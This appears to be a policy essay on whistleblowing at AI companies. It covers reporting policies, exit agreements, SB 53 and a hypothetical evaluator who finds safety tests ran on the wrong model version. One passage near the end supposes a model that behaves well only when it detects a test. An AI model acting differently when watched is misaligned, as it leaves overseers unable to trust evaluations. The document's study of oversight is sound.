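A company can also weaken dissent, deliberately or not, by reorganising the teams whose job is to raise concerns. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models could cause catastrophes. The company was reportedly streamlining before going public, and had given senior staff on other teams responsibility for particular dangers. The change came at the end of July, the same month OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

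OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) corrected its own story and reported that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. The two descriptions may be closer than they sound, because employees could disagree about whether a team still exists after it loses its single leader and divides its work among several people.

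Outsiders can't tell from this why OpenAI made the change. A company might reorganise this way to quieten inconvenient experts, or because it wanted a cybersecurity specialist to handle cybersecurity. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had dissolved a seven-person team that worked to keep the company true to its founding mission. The team's leader, Achiam, said the research was wrapping up and became chief futurist, Tech Brew reported. That may well be the full explanation. It would be more informative to know whether people on either team could delay a release before the change, and whether they still could afterwards.

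### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's collection

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which advises AI company insiders, has published a broader set of cases. It found more than 70, and by March 2026 it had described 22 of them, covering seven companies. Six of the 22 involve named people, and the other sixteen involve anonymous sources who spoke to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026.

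The six named people fared very differently. Lukasz Krupski, who raised safety concerns at the car maker Tesla, is the only one AIWI describes as winning in court. He won two cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but has not found work. Shane Jones complained publicly about violent and sexual pictures from a Microsoft image generator and still works for the company. Three others founded organisations, including Timnit Gebru and Daniel Kokotajlo. Gebru lost her position at Google after executives blocked her research on the risks of language models from being published. Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI and risked about $2 million in equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

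AIWI reports that every named case led to some change at the company. But the collection, like other lists of well-known whistleblowers, is skewed towards warnings that had an effect, and it seems to leave out mistaken alarms. The six do not include Lemoine or anyone else whose central claim most experts reject. AIWI asked the whistleblowers to review their own cases but did not contact the companies.

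OpenAI accounts for six of the sixteen anonymous cases and xAI for five. These companies may give their staff more to complain about, or journalists may have better sources there. The cases also vary. One is about slow progress on data centres, and another is about a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in which engineers worried as much about their employer's customer as about their employer.

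The anonymous cases show what AI company insiders worry about. In April 2025, people at OpenAI said the company had cut safety evaluations from months to days and had tested earlier versions of its models instead of the ones it released. The evaluator in the earlier examples sends her email about that problem. AIWI doesn't report OpenAI's reply, so this is only one side's account.

In February 2026, insiders said OpenAI's security staff had built a version of ChatGPT to find leakers by comparing news stories with the company's internal messages, email and documents. It could show who had access to the leaked information. AIWI regards the tool as a deterrent to whistleblowers. Any company with valuable secrets might want a similar tool to catch spies, but it could be used just as easily to identify someone who leaked information about a safety failure.

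### Few psychiatric labels, many disputes over secrets

The public record contains little evidence of psychiatric labelling at AI companies. Of the seven people whose dismissals appear above, only Lemoine said anyone had questioned his sanity, and none reported that the company had ordered an examination. AIWI's summaries of its 22 cases do not mention the practice. This is weak evidence that it is rare, because managers can make such remarks in private and many whistleblowers hide anything to do with their mental health. But no AI case is comparable to Petitt's, and it would be wrong to suggest that the industry habitually sends its critics to psychiatrists.

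Companies cite confidentiality far more often. They gave it as the reason for dismissing five of the seven: Lemoine, Aschenbrenner, Balesni, Korbak and Wang. The others were Beiermeister, whom OpenAI accused of discrimination, and Kim, whose manager allegedly said that his project was not working out. Seven people are too few to estimate a percentage for the industry, and four of the five confidentiality charges came from one company.

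There are innocent reasons for the pattern. AI companies have secrets worth stealing, and an employee worried about a danger is more likely than most to want an outside opinion. Safety researchers also have to talk to outsiders as part of their work, so they have more chances to break a rule by accident. For the same reasons, a manager who wants to get rid of a safety researcher can probably find a breach.

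A confidentiality charge is also unusually hard to answer in public. Suppose the evaluator had shown two lines of the test log to a researcher at METR and asked whether the version numbers mattered. The company could fire her for sharing the log and never say whether the versions differed. To convince outsiders that the lines were harmless, she would have to show them the lines, and the company could then accuse her of a second breach.

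## What AI companies' procedures contain and what the evidence suggests they lack

If the evaluator's company had told its staff in writing which test details they could share with METR, she would have known whether she was breaking a rule. AI companies began publishing their rules for raising concerns only in October 2024, after a public dispute over what former OpenAI employees could say about the company.

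### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

On 17 May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed, so few people outside the company knew about it until Daniel Kokotajlo declined to sign. He estimated that the equity he was risking made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* estimates that more than 500 people may have signed.

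The next day Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not cancel anyone's vested equity. The company then dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreements and said it would release former employees from it, unless the clause also bound OpenAI. Anthropic also removed similar terms from its severance agreements.

On 4 June thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing such agreements, set up anonymous reporting, support open criticism, and not punish staff who share confidential information about risks. Six signed anonymously, including four current OpenAI employees. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

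The publicity about the exit agreements clearly worked, since OpenAI gave way within a day. The letter's effect is harder to establish, because OpenAI had opened its hotline two months before the letter. By the time OpenAI published its reporting policy in October, whistleblowers had also complained to the securities regulator, and Grassley (2024) had written to Altman that the agreements might be stifling disclosures to the government.

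### OpenAI's two routes

OpenAI's current *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) gives employees, interns and contractors several ways to report a concern, including a hotline that accepts anonymous reports and lets the company question reporters without learning who they are. OpenAI forbids retaliation against anyone who reports with a reasonable belief, and its definition of retaliation includes isolating people and reducing their responsibilities, as Thiokol did to Boisjoly. The definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management", and a manager who wanted a pretext for retaliation would probably try that exclusion first.

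OpenAI handles reports of misconduct differently from concerns about the safety of its technology.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| **Who handles it** | An investigation team, typically from compliance, employee relations or security | The compliance department, with experts on the subject |
| **What they try to establish** | Whether somebody broke a law or company policy | Whether the right people are deciding, with enough information |
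| **Formal investigation** | Yes | No |
| **First reply** | OpenAI aims for two business days | No stated deadline |
| **Later news** | An update within 30 days, in most cases | Notice that the review has ended |
| **Check for retaliation afterwards** | Possible after 30 to 45 days, for some reports | None stated |

The evaluator's email about the version numbers would normally count as a safety concern. Under the policy, the compliance department could find that the head of release and two executives had all approved the launch, and end its review without anybody opening the log. It could also decide that people with the wrong test results lacked enough information. OpenAI says that safety concerns depend heavily on context and that people can disagree about them in good faith. That is true of many concerns, but whether two version numbers match is a simple question of fact.

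OpenAI counts intentional breaches of its safety policies as misconduct, so the evaluator could get a formal investigation by accusing someone of deliberately using the old version. That gives her a reason to turn a technical question into an accusation. Misconduct also includes disclosing confidential information and using unapproved communication channels. If she reports the log and her manager reports her for messaging a friend at METR, the company would formally investigate her messages but not the log.

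AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI company and finds that it significantly or partially addresses 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. But OpenAI does not describe an appeal process, a way for dissatisfied employees to go directly to the board's safety committee, or any published figures. It is also unclear how independent the compliance department is from executives and lawyers. AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may do some of these things without mentioning them.

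OpenAI has also dropped a ban on staff trying to find out who made an anonymous report. The ban was in its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) but is not in the main text of the 2026 version, though OpenAI writes that it can't access the metadata that would identify the person. Colleagues can often guess who wrote a report from what it describes, so the ban is worth restoring, particularly because OpenAI's security staff have reportedly built a tool for finding leakers.

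*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI began introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. On the same day, the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which explains how it will investigate and disclose cases of models misbehaving. These disclosures tell outsiders about the models, but they don't show how many employees raised concerns, how many of those concerns anyone checked, or how many of those employees still work at the company. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) points out that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

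### What other companies have published

Anthropic published a narrower policy around the end of 2025. It covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic handles other misconduct under unpublished policies, according to AIWI. Staff can report anonymously through a system run by the hotline provider NAVEX, and outside organisations that test Anthropic's models also seem able to use it. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* mentions two other channels: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. An Anthropic employee with the evaluator's concern could use the anonymous channel if the scaling policy required tests on the version the company releases.

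Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published no whistleblowing policy by January 2026, though xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it has a private policy for its own employees. AIWI said that month that OpenAI was the only major AI company to have published its full policy, so Microsoft evidently had not published one. Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent are listed companies, so they must give American staff a confidential way to report accounting problems, but that requirement does not cover reports of a safety test run on the wrong model.

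A company may have a good whistleblowing policy without publishing it, or publish one mostly for show. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* raises the possibility that OpenAI's policy, published after the dispute over its exit agreements, is mostly for show. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 for stating clearly that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements can't stop staff from reporting safety problems. OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta and xAI scored 0. These scores measure what companies have disclosed, not how their managers respond when an employee raises a concern.

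Formal safety frameworks, in which companies describe how they will manage catastrophic risks, have similar gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median company scored 20 per cent on governance, but could raise that to 75 per cent by copying the best practice of its rivals on every point.

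### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the most serious safety risks. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The evaluator would probably be covered, but an engineer on the billing system who saw the same log might not be.

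SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous channel, give the person who made the report monthly updates during an investigation, and report to officers and directors every quarter. Developers must also tell employees about their rights and have a separate procedure for reports that implicate senior leaders. AIWI found no explicit commitment to any of these in OpenAI's policy except the anonymous channel. Monthly updates are also of little use to an employee whose concern is about something due to happen within days.

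A safety warning qualifies under the act only if it concerns a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The evaluator knows only that nobody has checked whether the new model is that dangerous, so her warning may not qualify.

The evaluator may do better by alleging a breach of SB 53 itself. When Bommasani and colleagues wrote in June 2025, a company could ignore its own safety policy without breaking the law. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and allows fines of up to $1 million if they violate it. If the framework commits the company to testing the version it releases, an evaluator who reports that it skipped the test is reporting a breach of the law. But Stelling and colleagues found many frameworks full of phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate", and such vague wording leaves employees with fewer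 breaches to report.

In the European Union, the whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. OpenAI's appendix for Europe extends protection to former employees, job applicants and suppliers where the law requires it, and to people who are unsure how a law applies. Employees still need to point to some law, but an invalid test could well breach the AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to manage serious risks.

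No single American law protects whistleblowers in every industry. The Supreme Court has held that employees who report securities violations only inside their company can't use the anti-retaliation rules of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law. AIWI warns that internal reporting may be riskier than external reporting, because over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve internal reporters. That figure proves little, because if over 90 per cent of all reports are internal, we would expect the same result even if internal and external reporting were equally risky.

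Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect AI workers who warn of serious dangers that aren't illegal. It would also stop companies from forcing whistleblowers' claims into private arbitration, and give those who win double back pay. It was still a bill in August 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues. That June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

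Until such a law passes, the largest gap will remain the lack of protection for staff who report a danger that breaks no law. Suppose a researcher finds that a model behaves well only when it detects a test, and the company's framework doesn't mention this problem. Most state laws would not protect her if she told the government, though New York's may. OpenAI's policy covers her concern because it includes any risk of harm to customers or society. But a court may not enforce that policy, since American technology companies usually reserve the right to dismiss staff for any lawful reason.

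### The evaluator's email, step by step

A company could combine the procedures from other sectors into one that deals with the evaluator's concern within days. In this version, she sends her email on Tuesday morning, three days before the release, to an intake officer who has no role in the release.

The officer acknowledges it within the hour. OpenAI's two business days, which apply to misconduct anyway, would use up most of the time before Friday. He asks her where the log is and what would show that she was wrong. She says a later set of results would. He then saves copies of the log and the release file, and records her duties, access, latest review and any personnel decision already under way. If her teamwork score falls on Wednesday, the company can see when it changed.

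From that moment until 60 days after the final answer, nobody may dismiss, discipline or transfer her, cut her access or refer her to a doctor without the consent of a reviewer outside her department. Decisions the company documented before her email can go ahead. If she had reported anonymously, the personnel department would send the reviewer every such decision about the testing team, so managers couldn't tell who had prompted the check. A pause would still hint at who had reported, so the reviewer would occasionally pause a decision about someone else.

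On Tuesday afternoon, before reading the evaluator's email, an engineer from another product team gets both files from the server and finds that their version numbers differ. The head of release says that the newer version has only a small update to shorten its answers, and that the old results still apply. He may be right, but no one can tell from the log.

The evaluator gets a written answer on Wednesday. It records that she and the head of release agree that the tests used the older version and that nobody has repeated them. An executive who did not approve the tests then gives his decision to release the model because the update was small. The evaluator can now see that his argument is weak, because nobody has measured whether the update affected the model's answers to dangerous questions.

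The evaluator appeals that evening to the board's safety committee, explaining which part of the answer she disputes. The committee has its own technical adviser because the directors can't judge this themselves. He suggests giving both versions 200 of the original test questions, all of which the model should refuse to answer. On Thursday the older version refuses 196 and the newer one 171. The committee postpones the release until the company has repeated the full tests. If the newer version had refused 195, the company could have released the model on Friday, and the evaluator would have had the same protection.

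On Friday the head of release tells the personnel department that the evaluator has sent part of the log to someone at METR and seems overwrought. The reviewer handles both remarks separately from the decision about the model, which continues without her. She gives the evaluator the accusation in writing and asks the head of release when he learned of the disclosure. The evaluator admits sending two lines. The reviewer finds that eleven colleagues sent METR similar extracts that year and that the company disciplined none of them. She recommends no penalty and a clearer rule for everyone.

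On the evaluator's health, the reviewer asks the head of release what he saw her do and why it makes her job dangerous. He can only say that she sent four emails in a week and looked tired. The reviewer refuses the referral and makes sure she knows about the company's confidential, voluntary counselling service. If there were real grounds for an examination, she and the company would choose the doctor together, and she would see everything the company sent the doctor.

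### Which steps have evidence behind them

Nobody has tested this procedure as a whole, and no AI company has published results for anything like it. The evidence for its parts comes from other sectors.

| Step | Evidence | What is still inference |
|---|---|---|
| An uninvolved person receives and checks the concern | Experiments suggest that people who took part resent an objector, but replications failed. The conflict of interest is plain without them. | That outsiders to a project understand AI tests well enough |
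| Hold on adverse action | Injuries fell after American courts let workers sue over retaliatory dismissal. Federal law allows a 45-day pause. | That a pause ordered by the company itself deters managers |
| Independent reproduction | Petitt's case shows how several people can appear to agree while relying on one source. | That it works for faults that appear only occasionally |
| Written answer | In an American survey, more employees cared about achieving something than about protection. | That a written answer makes them more willing to report |
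| Appeal to the board | Two objections reached the head of NASA in 2006. | That junior staff would dare to use it |
| Separate review of misconduct or health | Court findings show what happens when an employer combines the complaint and the referral. | How often separate review prevents this |

The evidence is strongest for penalizing retaliation and weaker for appeals. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had an appeals process for decades, but many of its staff are still afraid to object. This suggests that an appeals process can correct bad decisions without making people feel safer using it.

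An AI company could test the procedure cheaply by introducing it in a randomly chosen half of its teams, and in the rest six months later. During those six months, it could use hard garbling to ask everyone whether a manager had discouraged them from raising a concern. A large difference between the two groups would be better evidence than any in the table, at least about that company.

### Secrets and security

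AI companies' main objection to stronger rights for dissenters is that such rights could expose secrets. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections on this ground. OpenAI's page introducing its policy (2026) distinguishes raising a concern from revealing a trade secret. It cites national security as a reason to forbid revealing trade secrets, except where the law protects the disclosure. The danger is real, since a foreign spy, for example, could pose as a worried employee's confidant.

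But nearly all of the evaluator's procedure takes place inside the company, among people who have, or can easily get, access to the log. A good internal procedure should also reduce leaks, because an employee who has received a proper answer has less reason to call a journalist. Nobody has measured this at an AI company, though the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied tended to turn to outsiders over time.

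The harder cases involve employees who need outside advice before they report anything. The evaluator may be unsure whether a small update could matter, and reluctant to ask a colleague who works for the head of release. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders put a question anonymously to an independent expert they help choose, without revealing confidential information. The evaluator could ask whether a biological-weapons test remains valid after an update that shortens a model's answers, a question that reveals almost nothing confidential. Beri and Baker recommend that a government whistleblower office offer similar advice to people unsure whether they have reasonable grounds.

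Sometimes an employee can't ask for advice without revealing confidential information, as when a researcher has found a way around a safeguard. The company could appoint a few outside specialists and a lawyer in advance, bind them to confidentiality, and let any employee consult them without telling a manager. The company should not learn who called. It would also need to tell staff exactly what they may share, since one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 says the reason given was how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job.

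Outside evaluators could also reproduce disputed tests. In September OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that includes a commitment to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord's commitments "morally binding", according to Koch's *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026). Altman had said he would give outside evaluators "employee level" access, but the pilot programme OpenAI announced in November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An evaluator who sees only what the company chooses to show could not have repeated the test on the newer version without the company's agreement.

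A company that can't accept outsiders could set up an internal audit function. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes this as a team that examines how well the company manages its risks, is independent of senior managers, and reports directly to the board. Product teams manage the risks they create, and risk and compliance staff support and challenge them. Internal audit does neither job. Schuett suggests that it could also be a contact point for whistleblowers. The intake officer and the reviewer in the evaluator's case could both work there, and the log would stay inside the company.

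Other industries have used internal audit for decades, and studies associate it with better fraud prevention and stronger internal controls, though this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. Schuett also warns that audits slow work down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefit depends on whether the auditors can recognise a bad practice. Someone trained to find false invoices may not notice that a test covered the wrong model. Stelling and colleagues scored seven of the twelve company frameworks zero for internal audit, although some of those companies may have auditors whom their frameworks don't mention.

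### Whether staff could disclose whatever they liked

The main objection to the "Right to Warn" letter is that each employee would decide for herself what to publish. This objection is much weaker against a right to an answer and an appeal, because that right lets the evaluator make the company consider her concern but doesn't let her post the log online.

According to OpenAI's summary, European law may protect an employee who goes to the media if she has already reported the problem and nobody took appropriate action in time. It may also protect her if she reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent or obvious danger, or that reporting to the authorities would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. An AI company could apply the same conditions worldwide and also prohibit publishing instructions for causing harm. The evaluator could then tell a journalist that the company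 had tested the wrong version, but could not publish the test questions.

A company that adopted these conditions would have a strong reason to answer on time, because a late answer could release the employee from her duty to keep quiet.

### Delay, weak reports and real misconduct

If a company releases 40 models and major updates a year, staff object to four of them, and each objection takes three working days to settle, the delays total at most 12 working days. That seems modest if it catches one untested model. But the delay may fall on the most important launch, when a rival is about to announce something similar. The company could reduce it by accepting concerns while tests are still running and giving the safety committee a fixed deadline.

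It then has to decide whether the release goes ahead if the committee misses the deadline. Always going ahead would give managers a reason to stall, while always waiting would let any objector block a launch by filing a complicated appeal. A reasonable compromise is to wait only when the independent check has confirmed the factual part of the concern, as it did for the version numbers.

Better protection will also bring in more weak reports, some of them, as in the laboratory game, from employees who expect to lose their jobs. The intake officer records pending personnel decisions partly so that an employee can't stop a documented dismissal by filing a report the day before. But a manager who sees a report coming could document a dismissal first, so the reviewer should look closely at any decision that is only a few days old when the report is filed.

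Companies need enough staff to handle honest but mistaken reports. Even a good screener will pass on many concerns that turn out to be wrong, and most of these should end with a short check and a few sentences of explanation. An employee who appeals should have to say what is wrong with the answer, not just resend the same concern. A company that promises every reporter a written answer but employs only one person to write them will soon break that promise. Beri and Baker argue that whistleblower offices need enough staff to sift reports well, partly because this helps attract more reports.

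Finally, an employee who has done something seriously wrong might report a safety concern to protect herself. The hold would slow the company down but would not give her immunity. If she had copied the model onto a personal drive, the company could cut her access that afternoon, keep paying her, and ask the reviewer to confirm the decision within two days. It could then dismiss her after showing that it would have dismissed anyone else for the same thing. Many whistleblower laws already require this through burden shifting. The company would still have to check her safety concern by comparing the version numbers.

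The reviewer must be equally careful when a colleague makes the accusation. If a man on the evaluator's team says that she discriminated against him, he has also made a report. He deserves a prompt investigation of his complaint, and the same hold should protect him from her and anyone else who finds it inconvenient.
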